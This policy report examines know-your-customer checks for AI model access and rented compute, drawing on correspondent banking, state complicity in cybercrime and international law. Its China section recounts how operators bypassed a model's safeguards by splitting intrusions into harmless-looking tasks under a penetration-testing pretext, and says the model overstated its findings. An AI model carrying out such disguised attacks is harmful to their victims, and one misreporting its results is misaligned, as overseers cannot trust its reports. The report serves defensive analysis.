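# Know-your-customer rules for AI models and computing power when host governments shelter misuse

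## What is a know-your-customer check, and why does it depend on the customer's government?

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, then watches for activity that does not fit the answers. The law requires banks to do this. In the United States the duty comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act widened after the September 2001 attacks. Elsewhere it comes from national laws that follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Companies that sell access to AI models, or rent out the chips that run them, have begun to do similar checks. They worry about cyberattacks, weapons work and foreign militaries using computing power that export rules are meant to deny them.

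US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and regulators did nothing about it, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early proposal to extend banks' customer checks to AI. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. The paper cites an industry estimate that by 2022 financial institutions worldwide were spending $274.1 billion a year on compliance with financial-crime rules.

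### The steps of a check

The core of the check is Recommendation 10, one of FATF's 40 standards. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text published by FATF's Caribbean affiliate, requires a bank to identify and verify the customer, find the person who ultimately owns or controls it, understand what the relationship is for, and keep scrutinizing transactions for as long as it lasts. Other rules require the bank to rate the customer's risk, report suspicions and turn some customers away. Bank staff do this work, but at nearly every step they rely on officials in the customer's country.

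Identifying a customer means recording what the customer states about itself. For a person, that is a name, date of birth, address and identity number. For a company, the list that Egan and Heim adapt from banking covers the name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors and tax number. A government issued or recorded almost every item on that list.

Verifying the customer's statements means checking them against what Recommendation 10 calls "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". The sources must be independent of the customer, and in practice they are usually state bodies such as the passport office, the civil register or the company registry. A bank can learn to spot a forged passport, but it has no way to spot a real one that the passport office issued in a false name.

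Companies can own companies, so the name on the application may reveal very little, and the check also covers the beneficial owner. The global standards for bank supervisors, published by the Bank for International Settlements, follow FATF in defining this as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom someone else is making the transaction. Egan and Heim use a US Treasury definition that counts anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership. If five people own 20 percent each, none meets the ownership threshold, so the seller has to ask which of them controls the company. A company registry helps only if it collects owners' names, checks them and lets foreigners search. If it doesn't check them, the seller learns only what the filer claimed.

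A bank next asks what the account is for and compares the answer with trade licenses, tax returns or customs papers, all of which come from the host state. A provider of rented computing power has less to compare the answer with. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated plans "can be difficult to verify in practice", because training a model and running one both take a great deal of processing, and because some providers sell a "confidential" service that makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

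The seller then rates the customer's risk, and a high rating leads to enhanced due diligence, in which the seller asks for more documents and monitors the customer more closely. The rating also depends on the customer's country. When the customer is itself a bank, FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) tells the bank serving it to consider how good the customer's supervision is and whether the customer has faced a money-laundering investigation or regulatory action. A clean record is very weak evidence of low risk if the supervisor never carries out inspections.

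Once the account is open, the seller monitors it for activity that does not match the stated purpose. After US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began to split larger sums across days and accounts to avoid the reports, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same thing by splitting one large computing job into pieces that each stay under a reporting limit. When something looks odd, the seller usually has to ask someone abroad about it, such as the customer's bank or landlord, and that country's data-protection and bank-secrecy laws determine whether that person may answer.

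If the answer does not satisfy the bank, it files a report with its own government's financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports. That unit can pass the matter to its counterpart in the customer's country through the Egmont Group, a network of 166 units when Egan and Heim wrote. The outcome then depends on the police and courts in the customer's country, who can visit the address, freeze the money and arrest someone, or do nothing.

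Without outside help, a seller can only refuse the customer or close the account. That works only until the customer returns under a new name with a new certificate from the same registry.

### Selling to people the seller never meets

Unlike staff at a bank branch, correspondent banks, AI developers and companies that rent out computing power do not even see the customer in person.

Suppose an importer in Lima owes dollars to a supplier in Texas. The importer's bank has no branch in the United States, so it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, which makes the payment. The New York bank is the correspondent bank and the Peruvian bank is the respondent bank. According to FATF, large international banks typically act as correspondents for thousands of other banks. The correspondent generally has no dealings with the importer, and FATF says it need not check the respondent's individual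 customers. It checks the respondent, monitors the payments, and requests information when one looks strange. The New York bank therefore relies on a check of the importer that the Lima bank carried out under Peruvian supervision.

An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. An AI company keeps its model on servers it controls. The customer's program sends text over the internet and gets an answer back, and the company bills for the traffic without ever needing to meet the customer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls are feasible once a model is in use, sets an authenticated account and a traceable log of requests as its standard for API sellers, which falls short of the full check that regulators demand of banks. Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data,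 but only in defined circumstances. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud service keeps them for 90 on its standard tier. These logs record what an account did, but the person using the account may be a customer of the customer. This is called nested access, and it puts the AI company in roughly the same position as the New York bank.

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Many AI developers cannot afford a data center, so they rent remote access by the hour to machines that may be on another continent. Egan and Heim argue that rented compute is easier to control than sold chips, because a cloud provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a seller cannot recall a chip after shipping it.

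These sellers deal with strangers because their customers pay them to do business in places the customers can't easily reach, as the importer does with a bank in New York. Sellers could ask for more than they do. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says an AI company could ask for an identity document, a photograph, or a statement of intended use with supporting evidence. It could also build a risk profile, monitor what goes into and comes out of the model, or report to the police. All of this takes time and money, and it ties a person's legal identity to everything that person types, which for many users now includes matters they would tell a therapist.

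### A front company with genuine papers

A government might use a trading company to buy what sanctions forbid. The company's registry entry is real, and its director is a real person with a real passport who is paid to sign. When the company applies for an account at a local bank, the bank finds the documents in order, sees the director listed as sole owner, is told that the business is electronics, and rates the customer as ordinary. Dollar payments start to pass through a correspondent bank in New York that has never heard of the company. A year later, the company asks a cloud provider for access to several thousand AI chips, and it can now add a bank reference and a payment history to its papers. The cloud provider may think it has several independent pieces of evidence, but they all trace back to the government that arranged the deception.

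US prosecutors ran into this problem with banks in 2017, when they demanded that three Chinese banks hand over records of transactions by a defunct Hong Kong company that had fronted for a North Korean state body. According to *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations* (Howell, 2019), a federal judge's ruling, each bank refused, arguing that the request should go through the legal-assistance agreement between the United States and China. *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank*, by former federal prosecutor Stefan Cassella, reports that the US Justice Department had numerous unanswered requests to China in other cases. It waited nearly a year and sent two delegations there, without success, before asking the court to force the banks to comply.

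The judge did so, and set a penalty of $50,000 for each day of refusal, suspended while the banks appealed. They lost in the summer of 2019. One of the three had no American branch but held correspondent accounts in the United States, and the appeals court thought this connection enough, according to Justia's summary of *In re: Sealed Case* (2019). The American Law Institute noted that the sanctions stood even if Chinese law would have punished the banks for obeying. The prosecutors found a way round an unresponsive government because the banks needed dollars and Washington could cut them off. A cloud provider has no such hold over a foreign registry or police force, and can only close the customer's account.

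A recent and murkier parallel for computing power comes from Singapore, a country that does cooperate. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company there, became the largest buyer of Nvidia's AI chips in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) traces it from a firm called 7Road International, which changed its name in March 2023 and was an official Nvidia partner by that November. The same month, a newly formed company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. For *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, Liang (2026) visited Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years. The firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata, and the building's manager would not discuss the tenancy, citing Singapore's data-protection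 law. Megaspeed's auditors had given its accounts the most favorable opinion available in a period when its assets grew from $32.9 million to almost $3 billion within a year. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that a Thai affiliate's registered address was a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space.

None of this proves wrongdoing. Megaspeed describes its business as lawful and no authority has found that it broke the rules, although the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, citing a significant risk that chips would be diverted. Singapore is not sheltering anyone either. Its authorities have been investigating the company since February 2025 and joined US officials in inspecting its premises that June. But a seller who looked only at documents would have seen a valid registry entry, a named director and clean audits. Reporters and police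 officers had to visit in person to learn more. In a country where the police will not visit and a reporter who does may be arrested, a seller will have only the documents.

### De-risking and tiered access

De-risking means ending or refusing business with a whole category of customers, or a whole country, instead of judging each case. FATF describes it as avoiding risk rather than managing it, and fears that it drives payments into unsupervised channels.

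De-risking is tempting because one bad customer can cost a bank more in fines than it earns from all the honest ones in the same country, and a small account takes about as much checking as a large one. FATF lists penalties, compliance costs and lack of profit among the causes, and by 2016 it had acknowledged that de-risking had hurt correspondent banking in some regions.

Governments also restrict customers by country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since November 19, 2026, US rules have required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)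 presents this as a way to stop customers from avoiding chip restrictions by renting abroad. Under such a rule, the seller doesn't have to judge whether a Chinese customer is honest, but must still identify the customer's ultimate parent, which again means relying on the company registry.

A milder option is tiered access, which gives customers different capabilities or quantities according to who they are, where they are and what they want to do. For instance, a developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reserves customer screening for users with high output needs and also caps the number of requests. In BlueDot's example, a genuine security firm may use a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software so that it can repair them, but an unknown entity in North Korea may not. Those two customers are easy to tell apart, but it is much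 harder to place a security firm that looks genuine in a country where the registry will vouch for anyone. The seller cannot distinguish it from a front company, and honest firms there cannot clear themselves because their proof would come from the same registry. This raises the question of whether a seller must refuse the whole country when its papers cannot be trusted.

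## When does a government count as sheltering misuse?

Governments fail to stop misuse for different reasons, and a seller who cannot trust a country's official documents needs to know which reason applies. A state may leave the entries in its company registry unchecked because it is poor and has few clerks, or because it uses them as cover for its own agents. Only the poor state would welcome help in fixing its registry.

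A sheltering state is a government that knowingly tolerates, profits from or directs misuse based in its territory. In 2012, Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, drew up a ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks, running from states that prohibit them to states that carry them out. A five-step version is enough for this report.

### A scale of involvement

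A government shelters misuse when it knows about the misuse and could act but doesn't. The mildest form is indifference, usually because the victims live abroad. A government goes further when it profits, with officials or the treasury taking a share, when it protects the misuse by obstructing other people's investigations, or when it directs the misuse by giving the orders. A government that would stop the misuse but lacks the police, the laws or control of the territory is unable to act, and does not count as sheltering it.

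| Step | Does the government know? | Could it act? | Who benefits? | What follows a request for help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | Often only in part | No | The offenders | Agreement, then little result |
| Indifferent | Yes | Yes | The offenders | Delay or silence |
| Profiting | The officials who take money do | Yes | Officials or the treasury as well | Raids that miss the owners |
| Protecting | Yes | Yes | The state, in money or useful skills | Refusal, or a warning to the suspects |
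| Directing | Yes, it gives the orders | Yes | Mainly the state | Denial |

It is hard to prove from outside that a government knows about misuse, because no government admits it. A request for help is useful partly because the host can no longer plead ignorance once another country has sent it a name and an address. Outsiders can judge whether the host is able to act by looking at what its police do in other cases. If they can find an anonymous critic of the president within a day, they can probably find a building with 500 people in it.

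The steps describe how a government relates to one activity, so a country can stand on several of them at once.

### North Korea: direction

North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. The U.S. Treasury called the schemes "government-orchestrated" and put their revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024 (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, press release, March 2026). The state reportedly keeps most of the workers' wages. Amnokgang, a North Korean company, manages some of the worker delegations abroad, and in October the Treasury sanctioned another entity along with workers in North Korea and Russia (*US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*, The Korea Times, 2026).

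The most detailed evidence comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven countries that tracks breaches of UN sanctions. Its report *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) ties North Korean programmers to ministries and party bodies already under UN sanctions, and finds delegations in at least eight countries. North Korea lets very few citizens travel or use the open internet, so programmers could hardly earn foreign wages in such numbers without official permission.

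Even if a state directs the program, it may not have ordered everything the workers did. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) faults the MSMT for blurring two groups, workers who earn wages (typically $3,500 to $10,000 a month) and the military's trained hackers. In 2024 probable IT workers stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from a game called Munchables, managed to cash out only $6,220, and then gave the rest back. An intelligence service would presumably have planned how to launder the money, so the theft looks more like the work of employees who saw an opportunity.

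AI helps the workers pass as someone else. MSMT describes a campaign that used ChatGPT and similar tools to invent applicants for remote jobs. OpenAI reported in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it had banned accounts that prepared suspect job applications in ways consistent with the North Korean schemes, but it could not determine the users' location or nationality. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news item on Google's threat findings, reports that a hacking group linked to North Korea used Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets.

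Pyongyang rejects these accusations. After eleven countries issued an alert about the workers in mid-2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson called it illogical for the United States, with "the biggest cyber force in the world", to complain of cyber threats, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says US-led cyber threat warnings are bid to smear its* (2026). In October the ministry dismissed another joint statement as a "strategic failure", as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported. In both responses, Pyongyang attacked the accusers' motives and did not address the money trail.

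### Russia: toleration, with exceptions in both directions

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the gangs behind it have worked from Russia, and several wrote their programs to shut down on computers set to Russian. In May 2021, an attack by the DarkSide gang closed the Colonial Pipeline, a main fuel line to the US East Coast. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government had taken part, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the attackers.

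Russia cooperated with the United States for a short while. In January 2022 its security service, the FSB, detained 14 suspected members of a gang called REvil and said it had acted at Washington's request. The raids showed that Russia was able to act against such a gang. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Russian courts later convicted eight of the men, mostly over stolen payment-card data, and released four of them in 2025 for time already served.

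At the June 2021 Geneva summit, President Putin told President Biden's side that American agencies had ignored dozens of Russian inquiries about cyberattacks. Russia also points out that its constitution forbids extraditing citizens. That is little evidence for or against sheltering, since Brazil does not extradite its native-born citizens either. The test is whether a country prosecutes the people it will not extradite, and after 2022 Russia seldom did so when the victims were Western.

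Some governments do more than ignore gangs. In 2019 the US Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, who led a gang called Evil Corp, had also been working for Russia's FSB. Britain's National Crime Agency added in 2024 that Russian intelligence had given the gang espionage tasks against NATO countries, and that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former FSB officer, had used his connections to shield it. If these claims are right, Russia protected Evil Corp and at times directed it. By contrast, Russia only tolerates Qilin, a gang based there that MSMT classes as criminal and not state-sponsored. Qilin leases its ransomware to outsiders, and since at least February 2025 its customers have included a North Korean state group, which used it on an American healthcare provider.

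AI companies see misuse by both suspected Russian state operators and Russian-speaking criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operator whose work matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them Ukrainian, and stole the software for a military drone's vision system. Anthropic also banned Russian-speaking criminals who had moved from hacking hotel-booking platforms to stealing AI companies' access keys. These criminal cases cannot count as evidence about Moscow's conduct, because Anthropic identifies a language and a motive but no country, and one of the gangs included Ukrainian speakers.

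### Cambodia: alleged official profit

Scam compounds are guarded buildings whose occupants, many of them trafficked and held by force, run fake romances and investment schemes online. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs were forcing about 100,000 people in Cambodia to do this work. The US Institute of Peace put the proceeds at over $12.5 billion a year, roughly half of Cambodia's formal economy. Amnesty International identified 53 compounds in 2025 and found that most had escaped police investigation or kept operating after a raid.

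Cambodian officials are accused of profiting from scam compounds. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a tycoon and ruling-party senator, over the abuse of trafficked workers at a resort he owned. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group and a former adviser to two prime ministers, with running forced-labor scam compounds and bribing officials to keep the police away. They also moved to seize bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. Prince denied the charges, which no American court has tried. The US government also cut Huione, a Cambodian payments group, off from US banks.

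Cambodia's government says that it doesn't protect lawbreakers and would cooperate with requests backed by evidence. It can point to a crackdown in July 2025 that led to more than 1,000 arrests. In January 2026 it also arrested Chen and sent him to China. Skeptics can answer that it arrested Chen only after the American indictment had made him a liability, and that the July raids caught far more workers than owners.

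The evidence better supports saying that the government profits from the industry than that it directs it. Nobody has shown that the cabinet planned the industry, and a senator's income from it does not make it state policy. But when an illegal trade is worth half as much as the legal economy, the people who would have to close it down include many who depend on it for income.

Chatbots suit scams well. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organized-crime scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used the company's models to work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodia-linked network that posed as a dating agency to young men in Indonesia and used an automated chatbot for part of the conversations.

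### China: state hacking and ordinary fraud

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a state using a commercial AI model, which it attributes to China. In mid-September 2025 the company detected the operation, which had about 30 targets, including large technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of the model. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses.

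Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data. In a typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the accounts as it found them.

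Anthropic calls the operators "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which would put the case at the top of the scale, but it has not published how it reached that conclusion. Beijing usually answers such accusations by saying that it opposes hacking and that the accusers lack proof. Outsiders cannot check either side's claims in this case.

The company's 2026 report is more useful because it gives confidence levels for some of its judgments. It links one group of accounts to municipal police and state security offices. Users of those accounts queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily briefings on overseas dissidents from official templates. For two other operations, the company considers a contractor more likely than a state body, with medium confidence in one case and low in the other. OpenAI found something similar. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to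 Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user tied to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused.

Contractors make the top of the scale harder to apply. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Shanghai company, with hacking for China's security ministries. They said i-Soon sometimes hacked on the ministries' orders, and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then offered them the stolen data. A state that buys such data did not order the theft, but its payments sustain the trade.

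A case from Changsha is harder to classify. Anthropic traced an espionage operation to Chinese-speaking users there, two of them undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. They scanned foreign government networks and collected American military documents, as a state might want. But their hands-on break-ins hit only Chinese victims, which gives the Chinese police a strong reason to arrest them. The evidence would look much the same whether they were students building a portfolio or contractors in training.

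Commercial misuse can happen without any government involvement. One Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks in April 2026. Chinese AI companies have also harvested Claude's answers to train their own models. There is no sign in Anthropic's evidence on the dating apps that officials ordered, shared in or knew about them. Anthropic does not sell to China, so every user there is breaking its rules, but Chinese police have no duty to enforce a foreign company's terms of service. Fraud against foreigners is different, and if American investigators sent Beijing the studio's name and got no answer, it would be fair to call the government indifferent.

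China's role in hosting North Koreans is easier to judge. MSMT counted 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers there, far more than anywhere else, and named several of the companies they worked through. It also found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money. Chinese police can find a company whose name and city are public, and the UN Security Council has ordered every member state to send such workers home. It is therefore hard to deny that the Chinese government is at least indifferent, though no one has shown that it receives a share of the money.

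### What international law requires

The basic rule is that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. It comes from a 1949 International Court of Justice ruling against Albania. In October 1946 two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it had known of them and had warned no one.

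The court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But it accepted that the injured state often cannot gather proof inside another country, so it allowed indirect evidence, provided that the inferences left no reasonable doubt. Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have seen the minelaying. The judges also condemned Britain for sweeping the channel afterwards without permission, partly to collect evidence. Suspecting a neighbor of sheltering attackers does not by itself entitle a state to enter its territory to investigate.

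In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN wrote a matching norm for cyberattacks, under which states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The General Assembly called on all members to follow it. A second group explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps within its capacity. The group added that a state need not monitor every network, and that an attack from its territory does not by itself make it responsible. The norm is voluntary, but France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that the Corfu duty binds states online. Britain and Israel have said that no such binding rule yet exists for cyberspace.

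The norm's wording may also exclude private crime, such as a gang robbing pensioners, because in general only states commit internationally wrongful acts. Even state espionage, which Anthropic described in 2025, breaks no clear rule of international law unless it involves something more, such as damage.

Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as reflecting customary law, which binds all states. The test is strict. Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica, but in the same judgment the court found no complicity because nobody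 had proved that Serbia knew of the genocidal plan when it gave the aid. Article 16 also applies only when the wrongdoer is a state. It could cover a government that knowingly helped North Korea launder stolen money, but not one that helped Cambodia's gangs or Qilin's criminal owners.

If a government directs private hackers, their acts count as its own, though the International Court of Justice has required proof that the government controlled the particular operation. Security Council orders are the firmest law here. Resolutions 2375 and 2397 bar work permits for North Koreans and required members to repatriate, by December 2019, those earning income abroad. Both resolutions bind China and Russia, regardless of their views on the Corfu Channel rule that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights.

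These rules are hard to enforce because the court can hear cases only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China have not accepted it in general. A company that sells AI access can turn a customer away without a breach of international law, so it can act on far less evidence than a court would require, and nobody reviews its decision.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

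A UN panel of experts used to judge compliance with the sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024 while China abstained, and the United States and ten allies took over the work as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). MSMT argued in its first report that the panel's end had left the world without an effective monitor. North Korea's UN mission calls the team an illegal body with no link to the UN, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The mission has a point about the team's standing, but that does not rebut the team's findings about the wages. Many of the team's footnotes cite only "MSMT Participating State information", which outsiders cannot check, but others cite security companies and criminal indictments, which outsiders can check.

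AI companies are becoming another source of evidence. They see offenders at work, sometimes before any victim does, but only on their own services. Anthropic also competes with some of the Chinese companies it accuses. Its attributions are most persuasive when it gives reasons for them.

The most practical way to tell a weak state from a complicit one is for another government to send a specific request, offer to pay for forensic work, and see what happens. A weak state will usually accept, whereas a complicit one raises objections or raids an empty building. The Philippines had scam compounds much like Cambodia's, and a town mayor, Alice Guo, was deeply involved in one. The national government banned the offshore gambling companies that had served as cover, and in November 2025 a court sentenced Guo to life in prison. Her corruption did not make the Philippines a sheltering state, because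 the national government acted against her.

The test fails when a government is both weak and complicit, which is common, since officials who take bribes have good reason to keep the cybercrime unit small. It also misses harm within the country. Anthropic found a consultant in Mali using Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which covered about 25 million SIM cards and left out the court orders that Malian law requires. The Corfu duty protects other states, so it doesn't cover Malians spied on by their own government. Whether the harm crosses a border hardly matters to a seller checking customers, because any request to the authorities about that consultant would have gone to the government he was working for.

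Critics also object that powerful states apply this label to rivals and spare their friends, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training rebels against Nicaragua's government. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware had turned up on the phones of journalists and activists. Israel's defense ministry had licensed the exports, so the government knew about the trade and could have stopped it. Israel says it approves sales only for fighting crime and terrorism. The State Department said at the time that it was taking no action against the governments of the countries where the blacklisted companies were located.

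That does not make the accusations against North Korea any less true. But it is a problem if one government's list decides who may buy a service, which may happen now that Washington has written countries that "tolerate evasion" into its chip rules. The same questions about knowledge, capacity, benefit and response apply to any country, including the United States. MSMT lists Americans among the people who help North Korea's IT workers find jobs and move their pay. One of them, Christina Chapman, kept laptops running in her Arizona home so that the workers would seem to be in the country. In July 2025, a US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

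## How do banks vet foreign banks whose customers they cannot see?

A bank in New York has to decide whether to hold a dollar account for a particular foreign bank whose customers it will never meet, but it seldom has to decide whether a foreign government shelters crime.

### One payment through three banks

Suppose a mining equipment dealer in Cusco, Peru, owes $40,000 to a pump maker in Houston. The dealer uses a small local savings bank that has no account abroad. The savings bank keeps dollars at a larger bank in Lima, and the Lima bank keeps dollars at a correspondent bank in New York.

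The dealer signs a transfer order, and the savings bank takes $40,000 from the dealer's account. It sends the Lima bank an instruction with the amount, the dealer's name, address and account number, the pump maker's bank details and perhaps an invoice number. The Lima bank checks the names against sanctions lists, takes the money from the savings bank's account and sends a similar message to the New York bank. The New York bank also checks the names, takes the money from the Lima bank's account and pays the pump maker's bank in Houston. Each bank changes a balance on its own books, so no cash leaves Peru, and each relies on the message from the bank before it.

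| | Savings bank in Cusco | Bank in Lima | Bank in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer's name and account number | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Lima passes them on |
| Identity papers and owners | Yes | Only if it asks Cusco | Only if it asks Lima, which asks Cusco |
| Dealer's past payments | All those from this account | Those sent through Lima | Those that reached New York |
| Whether the pumps exist | Could visit and look | No | No |

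The payment message may contain little information. If the Lima bank leaves the savings bank out of its message, the New York bank will mistake the dealer for a customer of the Lima bank. US law requires banks to record and pass on the sender's details for transfers of $3,000 or more, but a bank in the middle of the chain does not have to look for details it did not receive. In 2020 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury agency, proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for payments that cross the US border. It withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

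### What FATF expects of the correspondent

A foreign bank must pass the ordinary customer checks in Recommendation 10. CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13* lists five further duties for cross-border accounts. The bank providing the account (the correspondent) must learn what business the foreign bank (the respondent) does, and use public information to assess its reputation and the quality of its supervision. It must also assess the respondent's controls against money laundering, get approval from its own senior managers, and settle which bank is responsible for what. Where the respondent's customers can use the account directly, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent has checked them.

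FATF's 2016 guidance describes how a bank (the correspondent) would vet a foreign bank (the respondent) that uses its accounts. The correspondent first establishes who owns the respondent, using sources such as company registries and registers of banking licenses. It asks what sorts of customers will use the account, how many payments to expect and of what size, and whether other banks will send payments through it. It confirms that an auditor tests the respondent's controls. For a riskier bank, it may interview the compliance staff or visit in person. The two banks can then sign an agreement that limits the types or volume of payments. FATF never allows simplified checks for these accounts because it considers them inherently riskier than domestic ones.

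Once the account is open, the correspondent looks for payments that do not fit what the respondent told it to expect. When it finds one, it sends the respondent a request for information. It might ask how long the dealer has been a customer, who owns the dealership, where the money came from and what the pumps are for. FATF notes that in practice this request comes after the payment has gone through, so a bad answer can help only with later payments. In riskier relationships the correspondent can monitor payments in real time. If the respondent is slow to answer, the correspondent may report the transaction as suspicious, and FATF advises correspondents to consider a respondent's past failures when deciding how closely to monitor it.

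### The American rules

Most dollar payments between countries pass through New York, so the US version of these duties matters well beyond the United States. The US duties are set out in three sections of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

Section 312 requires due diligence on every foreign correspondent account. The FFIEC, a council of federal regulators, publishes the manual that US bank examiners use to check compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists what a bank must weigh, as appropriate, about the foreign bank, or respondent: its business and markets, the purpose of the account, the length of the relationship, its record on money laundering, and the supervisory regime of the country that licensed it. If a company owns the respondent, the bank should also consider the supervisory regime in that company's home country, as far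 as it can reasonably find out about it.

Section 312 demands enhanced due diligence when the respondent holds any of these licenses:

- an offshore license, which forbids the bank to serve the citizens of the issuing country or deal in its currency;
- a license from a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative on money laundering, if the United States belongs to that body and its representative agreed;
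- a license from a country that the Treasury has singled out for special measures under section 311.

An offshore license deserves suspicion because the government that issues it has little at stake. If the bank launders money or collapses, the victims live in other countries.

Enhanced due diligence requires the US bank to monitor the respondent's account more closely and review the respondent's anti-money-laundering program. The US bank must also find out whether the respondent holds accounts for other foreign banks that use the New York account. If the respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the US bank must identify everyone who owns 10 percent or more, a stricter test than the 25 percent used for ordinary companies. The rule counts a family as one owner, down to first cousins, so a ruling family cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its shares among brothers. The US bank must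 have procedures for deciding when to refuse the account, suspend payments, file a report or close the account if it cannot complete these checks.

Section 313 bans accounts for shell banks. FATF defines a shell bank as one with no physical presence in the country that licensed it and no link to a regulated group under effective supervision. A local agent or a few junior staff do not count as presence, because the people who run the bank must be there too. The ban also covers indirect use. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Correspondent accounts for foreign "Shell" banks*, the US bank must take "reasonable steps" to make sure no shell bank uses someone else's account. In practice, foreign banks sign a form certifying this and renew it every three years.

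Section 319(b) gives the US government a way to get records held abroad. According to the FFIEC, the US bank must record who owns the foreign bank, unless its shares trade publicly, and who in the United States will accept legal papers for it. The Treasury or the Attorney General can then serve a subpoena on the foreign bank through that person. If the foreign bank refuses to comply, the government can order the US bank to close the account, and the US bank risks a penalty of up to $25,000 a day if it doesn't. Prosecutors used this power in 2017 against the Chinese bank that had no American branch.

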